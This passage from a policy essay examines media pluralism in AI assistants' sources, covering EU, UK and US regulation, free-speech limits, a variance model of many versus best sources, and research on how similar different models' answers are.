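| Service licensing one group, which blames the regulator | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Service licensing twenty groups, one synthesis that follows the majority | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Service presenting rival accounts with their sources | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first service has no external pluralism among its suppliers, however many titles the group owns. It could still have internal pluralism if the group's reporters quote all sides, as a good broadcaster's reporters would. But if the group never sends anyone to the council meetings, none of the service's users will hear about the complaints.

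The second service looks much better judged by its licences, but its answer can still offer fewer explanations than the newspapers do together. Summing the squared newspaper shares gives an index of 4,450, equivalent to about 2.2 equally common explanations, while the service's synthesis gives only one. The service could instead write that most reports blame the company while some blame the regulator or the council, and each user would then see more explanations than a reader of any single newspaper. In Napoli's terms, this would improve vertical exposure but might not improve horizontal exposure, because everyone would still get the same explanation first, in the same words, and any mistake in emphasis would affect all of them at once.

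The third service does best by Napoli's and Helberger's standards, and it attributes each framing to its source, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. Rival accounts are appropriate on the question of who deserves the blame, but a service that treats every disagreement as a contest between equals will also present the claim that boiling water removes lead as if it were as credible as a chemist's denial. Somebody must also choose which accounts to show. Two of them may come from the same press release, and residents without a newspaper behind them may not appear at all, which is again Karppinen's complaint.

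Baker would have been the hardest to satisfy. In each case one company decides what to retrieve and how to present it, so even the third service, which has a great deal of internal pluralism, leaves its owner with as much power as before. His reasoning calls for several separately controlled assistants. These would help only if they drew on different outlets, and Carragher and Carley found that assistants rank outlets rather similarly.

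### The European merger test

The European Union's European Media Freedom Act (EMFA), a regulation adopted in 2024, is the closest any of these laws comes to Baker. It recognises people's right to "a plurality of editorially independent media content", and its Article 22 requires member states to assess media mergers for their effect on pluralism, separately from the usual competition review. The authority has to consider:

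- the likely effect on public opinion and on the variety of media, including the owners' other business interests
- the safeguards for editors' independence
- whether the companies could survive without the merger
- any commitments the companies offer, and the Commission's findings on media freedom in its annual rule-of-law report

Carlini and Parcu, in *How article 22 aims to tackle market power*, cite Baker for the view that concentrated opinion power is a danger in itself, even if nobody abuses a market position. They also note that the criteria let the authority accept the loss of a separate owner in return for a promise of variety within the merged group. If a newspaper would close without a merger, the authority can approve the deal on the permanent condition that the new owner protects internal pluralism and editorial independence.

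The duty took effect in August 2025, and most countries have been slow to implement it. According to *Implementation stage of Art. 22 of EMFA* (2026), by CMPF, a media research centre in Florence, Croatia, Finland, Slovenia and Sweden had passed laws as of May 2026, and ten countries had drafts. Nine had no draft, including France, Hungary and the Netherlands. Denmark and Germany were partway through, while Italy and Portugal may be able to rely on older rules. In March the French Council of State rejected a complaint by campaign groups, ruling that it could not compel France to implement the Act. By the summer the European Commission had still not issued guidelines, and the new national laws mostly repeated the wording of Article 22, as CMPF noted.

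A board of national media regulators can intervene with a non-binding opinion. It first did so in April 2026, after the Hungarian group Indamedia bought Ringier's Hungarian titles. Media Board's *Acquisition of Ringier Hungary by Indamedia poses risks to media pluralism* (2026) explains that the tabloid *Blikk* gave Indamedia access to readers it had barely reached before, and that nobody in Hungary had assessed the deal. Hungary does have a procedure on paper, in which the competition authority must follow the opinion of its Media Council.

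The board responded differently in Belgium, where the publisher Rossel's purchase of its competitor IPM would leave it owning, alone or jointly, every French-language printed daily. The Belgian media regulator referred the case to the board, which declined to give a formal opinion because the case was "essentially national in nature", though it voiced concern. The competition authority then approved the merger with what CMPF calls light conditions. The Act's legal basis may explain the distinction, which seems odd if the aim is to protect readers. Afilipoaie and Ranaivoson point out in *The European Media Freedom Act* that the EU has no specific power to intervene on cultural matters here, so the Act relies on the reasoning of the internal market. Hungary has asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the whole Act, and the case was still pending in January 2026, when the civil rights group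 Liberties (2026) filed observations on it.

Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery also went through the new system. The Media Board's *Deliverables* page lists an opinion of 22 September 2026 on the Swedish media agency's draft assessment. Britain, outside the EU, had already decided against intervening on public-interest grounds, according to DCMS's letter of 5 August, *Proposed acquisition of Warner Bros Discovery by Paramount Skydance Corporation* (2026).

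Carlini and Parcu point out that only a merger triggers the test, so it misses concentration that already exists or comes from one company's growth. If OpenAI bought *Le Monde* once France had a compliant law, a French authority would have to assess the effect on pluralism. OpenAI's ordinary licence from *Le Monde* doesn't trigger the test because it gives OpenAI no control over the newspaper, even if the licence determines which French newspaper reaches millions of people through AI answers.

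The EU's AI Act covers training text through a required public summary, and the AI Office can now enforce its publication. The summary was not designed to protect pluralism. The first two invented services could file nearly identical forms, because both would answer yes to the question about commercial licences and neither would have to state how much of the text came from any one owner. The form also does not cover the text a service retrieves when someone asks a question.

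### British rules for AI summaries

Britain has gone further on retrieval, though mostly through competition law. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features, such as AI Overviews, and out of AI model fine-tuning. Google must also credit publishers with clear links. It has nine months to comply, so the full controls may not exist until March 2027. A second CMA rule, dated 17 June, gives Google six months to start ranking unpaid results, including in AI Overviews, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and to notify businesses of major changes.

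The first rule strengthens publishers in negotiations but could make the answers narrower. The BBC, a leading source in AI Overviews, may withdraw from them as it has from ChatGPT, and users who relied on its links would get other sources instead. Even a fair ranking, which applies the same criteria to every publisher, can put the *Guardian* first every time. Both rules apply only to Google's search business, so they do not cover ChatGPT or Claude.

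Links may not keep publishers in business either. The European think tank interface expects the loss of traffic to be uneven, with smaller and advertising-funded outlets especially exposed.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has more relevant expertise but fewer suitable tools. Ministers can ask it to examine how a media merger would affect plurality, but an assistant's sources can change overnight without any merger. In its strategy on AI, Ofcom (2026) describes "a bias against intervention" and a willingness to act promptly where necessary. The strategy includes useful research on how chatbots' language affects people's trust in them, but that research will not show whose reporting the chatbots use.

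### American rules on neutrality

The United States has regulated language models' answers, but only for models the federal government buys. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

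OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office, makes this a contract requirement. A vendor must supply its usage policy, model documentation, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency may ask for more, such as the results of political bias tests or the model's standing instructions on how to handle disputed questions. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

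Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems and calls only for due diligence on models that agencies get under a free open-source licence. Hickok (2026) objected that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

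The word "intentionally" leaves a more basic gap. Nobody at OpenAI set out to make GPT-4o kinder to the Chinese government in Chinese, and the Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo 3, could end up with a left-leaning corpus without anyone there wanting one. A model can inherit a strong slant from its text and still satisfy the second principle. The truth-seeking principle might cover slant that produces errors, but it would not cover a slant made of true statements. The basic disclosures also do not include a list of publishers.

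The order also shows how a government can define balance to suit itself. It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, but the budget office left that example out when it restated the principle. A later president could use a different example without changing the rule.

### The free-speech objection

A purchaser can choose what it buys, so the American rule is on fairly safe legal ground as long as it governs only purchases. Applying it to every assistant would be harder to defend legally. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media, the Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". It is less settled how far this protects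 text that a model generates.

The Court has allowed some duties to carry other people's speech. In 1969 it cited the scarcity of frequencies in upholding the fairness doctrine, which made broadcasters cover both sides of public controversies. Regulators dropped the doctrine in 1987, partly because they believed it led stations to avoid controversy. An assistant with a similar duty could likewise refuse political questions, which would be balanced but uninformative. In 1997 the Court narrowly upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, reasoning that it protected access to free television without favouring any viewpoint.

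European law puts more weight on the reader's right to varied media, but the EMFA is cautious too. Under its preamble, the Act should not be read as encouraging governments to set requirements for what newspapers print.

### Weighing the proposals

Disclosure interferes least with speech. IPPR wants standard "nutrition labels" that show people where an AI answer comes from and what shaped it. Brookings would make companies disclose the terms of their licensing deals and how they use the text. A label on each answer can cover retrieval only if it lists both the articles the software used and those it linked, and it can reveal very little about training. A regular public table of each owner's share of the text an assistant retrieves would probably be more useful, because a reader of one answer cannot tell that the same owner supplied the last thousand. Shares by owner would reveal much less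 than prices or ranking formulas, though companies will object that the table reveals commercial secrets.

Disclosure also makes audits possible. An auditor could put the same questions to each assistant every month and record which owners it cites, whether local questions lead to local reporting, and how often a disputed question gets more than one account. The first two are easy to count, but the third requires someone to list the disputed questions, which gives that person some of the power the audit was meant to check. Several auditors with published lists and different politics would be safer than one official body. The EMFA already provides for yearly monitoring of media markets by an independent academic institution, which could add assistants without a new regulator. I would start there and not attach penalties to the results until the measures had held up under a few years of criticism.

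Duties to include particular media are harder to defend. Brookings proposes inclusion requirements for local and independent outlets, modeled on the cable rules. Britain is extending prominence rules for public-service broadcasters and has brought smart speakers into broadcasting regulation, as SCL's *Ofcom updates about its progress implementing the Media Act* describes. But a cable company passes on a channel unchanged, while an assistant writes its own answer, so requiring it to include the BBC's account comes close to dictating what it says.

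A narrower duty would cover the assistant's search but not its answer. When someone asks about the town's water, the search would have to consider the local newspaper. That fits the economists' evidence too, since competing outlets tend to neglect minority subjects. The duty cannot bring in a publisher that has opted out, so in Britain it would be in tension with the control that the CMA has just given publishers. Any law that other countries might copy would also need to use the phrase "public-service media" with great care. In Hungary in 2025, where the government controlled state media, a duty to include public-service media in answers would have guaranteed the government a place in every answer.

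Public corpora avoid most of these problems because participation is voluntary. A national library can assemble newspapers and books, agree payment with the rights holders and offer the result to developers on equal terms, which would help most in languages with little open text. Norway's experiment shows that a library can gather the material and that publishers will agree to its use, at least for research, but it did not test a permanent service. A large developer could also ignore the corpus, or use it and still favour two newspapers in retrieval.

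IPPR's most ambitious idea is public funding for an AI news service led by the BBC. This would give the public an assistant under separate control, which Baker's argument supports and none of the other proposals provides, but it would also give another channel to the largest organisation in British online news. Whether the service would disperse power depends on how it works. If it summarised only BBC reporting, it would be a public version of the service that licenses one group. If it had to retrieve competitors' work, pay for it and show where the accounts differ, it could increase both external and internal pluralism, provided the government had no say in which accounts were included.

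## The argument for the best sources and the argument for many sources

Adding more publishers to AI answers can make the answers less accurate if the new publishers are less reliable than those already included. There are good arguments both for relying on the best sources and for drawing on many independent ones, and researchers can at least partly test the premises of each against evidence.

### Relying on the best sources

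The argument for selection has five premises:

1. On a given kind of question, some sources are more accurate than others.
2. Developers can know in advance which ones.
3. Filters and licences select those sources.
4. Models become more accurate as a result.
5. The gain in accuracy outweighs what the selection leaves out.

Sources clearly differ in accuracy. Developers can identify the most and least accurate in advance, because professional raters largely agree on them, though they agree less on the outlets in between. But a track record is a good guide only to similar questions. Anyone can check how accurately a newspaper reported past election results, though they will learn little from this about how it handles claims about a foreign government's secret weapons.

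The premise about filters and licences is the weakest as a description of current practice. The GPT-3 filter gave trusted and distrusted outlets almost the same scores, and licences often go to publishers with large archives or good lawyers. A defender can reply that developers could do better by blocking known fabricators and licensing work from specialists in each subject. That is fair, but it defends more careful selection than most developers have described.

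The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The premise is almost self-evident for retrieval, because a faithful summary of a false article is false. But small models lost no measurable accuracy on general benchmarks when researchers removed sites that had opted out from the training data, though medical text helped a little.

Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on what the excluded sources would have contributed.

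### Drawing on many sources

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. Even good sources are sometimes wrong about the same thing at the same time.
2. Independent critics can expose such errors.
3. Selection removes some of these critics along with the cranks.
4. Selection can therefore make shared errors harder to find.

Newspapers often depend on the same news agency, officials and experts, so one mistake can reach them all. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies.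 Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong. This would affect the best models most, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Shared errors also limit how much voting can help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These results support both arguments, because someone who could recognise the correct answer would nearly always have found it among the models' answers, but someone who couldn't would have done better to trust the best model than the majority.

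The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of critics in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who suppress an opinion because they are sure it is false assume that they cannot be wrong. In his view, human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct it through experience and discussion, so anyone who relies on it must keep listening to critics. Mill considered the objection that governments also levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement. He answered that acting on a belief that critics are free to attack is very different from assuming it is true in order to silence them.

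Mill's answer suggests a reasonable test for a corpus, even though he was writing about coercion and a developer that leaves out a website does not silence anyone. The test is whether critics can find out about the selection and challenge it. A filter with published code and blocklist passes, but a confidential corpus fails because excluded critics cannot tell that they were excluded.

### Does diversity beat ability?

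Supporters of diversity often cite a more mathematical argument. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each problem solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward whenever one of its steps landed on a higher value. When it got stuck, the next solver continued from the same point. Groups of the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also offered a theorem giving conditions under which a random group does better.

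In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson replied that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem compares a group of copies of the single best solver with a random group so large that it almost certainly contains every type of solver. By assumption, all the types together always find the highest value and the best solver alone sometimes does not, so little remains to prove. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and these did worse than the typical random group. Romaniega (2023) extends the criticism to the political theorist Hélène Landemore's use of the theorem to argue for democracy.

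In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues defend the simulation but not the broad conclusion. In their replication, the random group won 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But because the values were completely random, a solver that did well on one problem had no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers were just lucky. When the researchers made neighbouring values similar, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of experts usually won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that such models cannot reliably show when diversity wins.

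A more basic problem with applying the simulation to news is that every solver can see whether a new value is higher than the old one, so a bad suggestion does no harm. Readers usually cannot tell which of two reports is true, which is why they look for reliable sources, and a fabricated report can leave them worse off.

A developer can select sources without losing careful dissenters if it judges outlets by the accuracy of their past claims rather than by fame or agreement with other outlets. Well-supported criticism also tends to reach established newspapers eventually, so a selected corpus may contain it after a delay. The main danger is that an error persists because the people who could have corrected it were never included.

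### When twenty weaker sources beat five better ones

A simple model shows what the trade-off depends on. Suppose several sources each estimate the lead level in a town's water. Each source's error averages zero over many such questions and has variance *v*, so a lower *v* means a more accurate source. Any two sources' errors have correlation *r*. A reader combines the estimates using weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1. The variance of the combined error is

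*v* Σ*w*ᵢ² + *rv* Σ*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ

where the second sum covers every pair of different sources, counted in both orders. Because the weights add up to 1, that sum equals 1 − Σ*w*ᵢ². The variance is therefore

*v*[*r* + (1 − *r*)Σ*w*ᵢ²]

If the weights are market shares, Σ*w*ᵢ² is the concentration index (HHI) divided by 10,000. The table gives the result for four groups of equally weighted sources.

| Sources | *v* | *r* | Variance of the average |
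|---|---|---|---|
| Five better sources | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.384 |
| Twenty better sources | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.336 |
| Twenty weaker, fairly independent sources | 1 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| Twenty weaker sources that mostly copy | 1 | 0.6 | 0.62 |

Twenty weaker sources do better than the five good ones as long as the correlation among the weaker sources is below about 0.35. Adding fifteen more good sources of the same kind helps little, because the variance cannot fall below *rv*, which is 0.32 here.

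Correlation also determines how much concentration matters. In the invented country, a merger raised the HHI from 1,750 to 2,350. If *v* is 1 and *r* is 0.1, the merger increases the variance by 21%, from 0.258 to 0.312. If *r* is 0.6, the increase is under 4%. Separate owners add little to accuracy when their newspapers were all copying the same reports.

Sources can also lean the same way on every question, for instance if all of them underestimate lead because they use the same test kit. If this shared bias is *b*, the average squared error becomes

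*b*² + *v*[*r* + (1 − *r*)Σ*w*ᵢ²]

and no number of sources reduces the first term. A shared bias of 0.5 would be enough to make the twenty independent sources slightly worse than five unbiased good ones.

A language model is only loosely like such an average. Many claims are not numbers, and there is no midpoint between blaming the water company and blaming the regulator. A model can also exaggerate a majority, as the invented service did when its single synthesis always blamed the company. Models may learn to rely on some sources more than others, as the experiment with invented aliases suggested, so a source's weight may not match its share of the text. Nobody knows *r* for real newspapers. Estimating it would require the true answers to many questions that several newspapers had covered.

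### Vaccines, weapons and a town's water

In 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine. Brian Deer, a reporter for the *Sunday Times*, revealed that the study's lead author, Andrew Wakefield, had received undisclosed payments from lawyers preparing a case against vaccine makers. Large studies, including a Danish one of more than 650,000 children, found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Other good sources thus corrected an error made by one of the best. The many websites that repeated the claim added almost no evidence, because they relied on the same paper.

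A different vaccine better illustrates the argument for many sources. Anyone can report a suspected side effect to VAERS, an American government database, and a single report proves very little. In 1999, 15 reports of a rare bowel blockage led health officials to suspend a new rotavirus vaccine, but it took later studies to confirm the risk. A model trained on VAERS reports as if they were findings would learn many false claims, but a system that excluded them could miss the next such warning.

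Press coverage of Iraq in 2002 and 2003 is the strongest case for independent critics. Prominent American newspapers reported that Iraq had, or was close to having, weapons that inspectors failed to find after the invasion. In May 2004 the editors of the *New York Times* acknowledged that some of the paper's coverage "was not as rigorous as it should have been". Its reports had often relied on Iraqi exiles who wanted the government overthrown, and on officials who believed the same exiles, so the officials' apparent confirmation was not independent.

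The Washington bureau of Knight Ridder, a chain of about 30 American newspapers, was more sceptical and was largely right. A developer who chose only the most famous papers would have missed its reporting, but one who chose by professional standards would have kept it. The *Washington Post* had also printed doubts, though often not on the front page, as its media reporter found in 2004. The best sources therefore included some of the criticism but gave it too little weight.

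Iraq's state media also correctly denied that the weapons existed. But they would have denied it even if the weapons had existed, so their denial was not evidence. A critic is useful only if what it publishes depends on what is true, and a hundred outlets that repeat a government's line regardless of the facts do not meet that condition.

In a town with one newspaper, Σ*w*ᵢ² is 1 and the variance is simply *v*, however many national publishers a developer pays. The only way to reduce it is to find another kind of source, such as residents who test their own taps. Suppose the newspaper's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.64, and the residents' errors have one of 1.6. Even if the errors are independent, giving both sources equal weight makes the estimate worse, with a variance of 0.80. Giving the residents a weight of 20% improves it to 0.51. In general, a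 weaker source deserves some weight as long as

*r* < σ₁ / σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the better and the weaker source. Here the limit is 0.5. Residents who test their own water could well be below it, but residents who only repeat what they read in the newspaper would not.

### False balance and questions of value

Critics of journalism use the term "false balance" for giving equal weight to unequal sources. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to warming and the view that natural causes alone explained it, although scientists had largely come to agree that humans contributed. Such articles can mislead readers. In a 2013 experiment, Graham Dixon and Christopher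 Clarke found that people who read a "balanced" article about vaccines and autism became less certain that vaccines were safe.

These studies are a good reason not to give every critic equal space in an answer, but they do not support relying on a few prestigious newspapers. The four newspapers would have scored well on almost any reliability rating, yet they all made the same error because they followed the same professional habit. Coverage has since improved. An assistant can mention a dissenting claim and say how much evidence supports it, which also prepares users who meet the claim elsewhere.

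Balance is more appropriate when people disagree about values. The idea of error variance only applies if there is a true answer, and there may be none to how much a water company owes the people it has harmed. Newspapers that disagree about this are not making errors that averaging could cancel out. Reliable sources still matter, because people need to know how many residents fell ill before they can judge what is fair.

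A disputed border usually involves both kinds of question. India and Pakistan each control part of Kashmir and claim more of it. Where the line of control runs is a question of fact, but who ought to govern the territory is a question of law and value. If a developer licenses the most accurate newspaper in Delhi and none in Pakistan, that newspaper may report every clash correctly and still print India's official map, since both countries punish publishers who depart from their official maps. Adding ten more Indian newspapers would not help, but adding a Pakistani one would, provided the assistant attributed each claim instead of combining them into a border that neither country recognises.

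Models seem inclined to agree on questions that divide people. *Who Owns That?* (2026) compared human and model judgements about who owned an object in 42 scenarios. The models reached a general consensus in 28 scenarios, while people did so in only 18. In one scenario where people disagreed, the models favoured the person who made the object over the person who supplied the material.

### Why different models give similar answers

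If developers select similar sources, their models might give similar answers. Researchers agree that models' answers are somewhat alike but disagree about how much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same open-ended questions. These scores compare overall meaning and need a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same question typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Still, when they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

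In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures to compare 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended questions. On their scale, 1 means answers from two different models are as similar as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are as different as answers to random questions. Similarity in overall meaning scored 0.91, but one measure of shared wording scored 0.34. Between 2024 and 2026, models grew less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly.

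Models may still be converging on what they treat as important. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared models with people who had highlighted web documents for their own purposes. In a typical document, where each reader or model marked 14 of 70 sentences, two readers had 4.1 sentences in common and two models had 8.7. After a chance correction that accounted for sentence position and length, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. This result is more relevant to framing than shared wording is.

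Post-training is one likely cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 that were post-trained in different ways from the same pretrained model. They collected 16 answers to each question and measured how much the meanings varied. Averaged over 15 tasks, the two fully post-trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the pretrained model's variety. Versions trained only with rewards for good answers, without example answers or preference judgements, kept 93%.

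Some of this variety consisted of wrong answers and was not worth keeping. On one programming test, only 38% of the drop came from reduced variety among correct answers. But the version trained to reason step by step also lost 78% of its variety on a set of conversations about contested values. Its first stage of post-training, which used answers from just two other models, caused most of the overall loss. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise found that larger models gave more varied answers before post-training and less varied ones after.

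These experiments measured variety within a model, but using similar example answers could also make different developers' models resemble one another. Pretraining seems to influence which answers the models converge on. When Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, put a helpful assistant's opening words before a request to a Llama 3.1 model that had not been post-trained, the model compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. Under the same conditions, three pretrained models from different developers each compared doubt most often to a shadow and language most often to a bridge.

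Fortier and colleagues also tried to change these preferences by adding an implausible metaphor, time as a sandwich, to the example answers. One copy had no effect, but five to seven copies did. The models' preferences may come from similar pretraining text, but the researchers could not predict which comparison a model preferred just from how often each appeared in that text.

Post-training therefore explains much of the narrowing that researchers have measured, while pretraining probably helps determine what remains. None of these experiments changed which publishers were in the corpus, so they cannot show how much filters or licences contribute. To find out, researchers would have to extend the matched-model test from a single licence to whole selections of publishers.

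The evidence for retrieval is more direct. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. They calculated an effective number of distinct claims, much like the effective number of owners in a market. It was 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model they tested, and 3,110 for the top pages of a Google search, or 18.7% more. Retrieval made the models' answers more varied, and the gain was larger for countries whose search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73).

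That correlation covers only 13 groups of topics, but it fits the argument for many sources. However, the measure counts false claims the same as true ones, so some of the added variety may be errors that careful selection is supposed to keep out.
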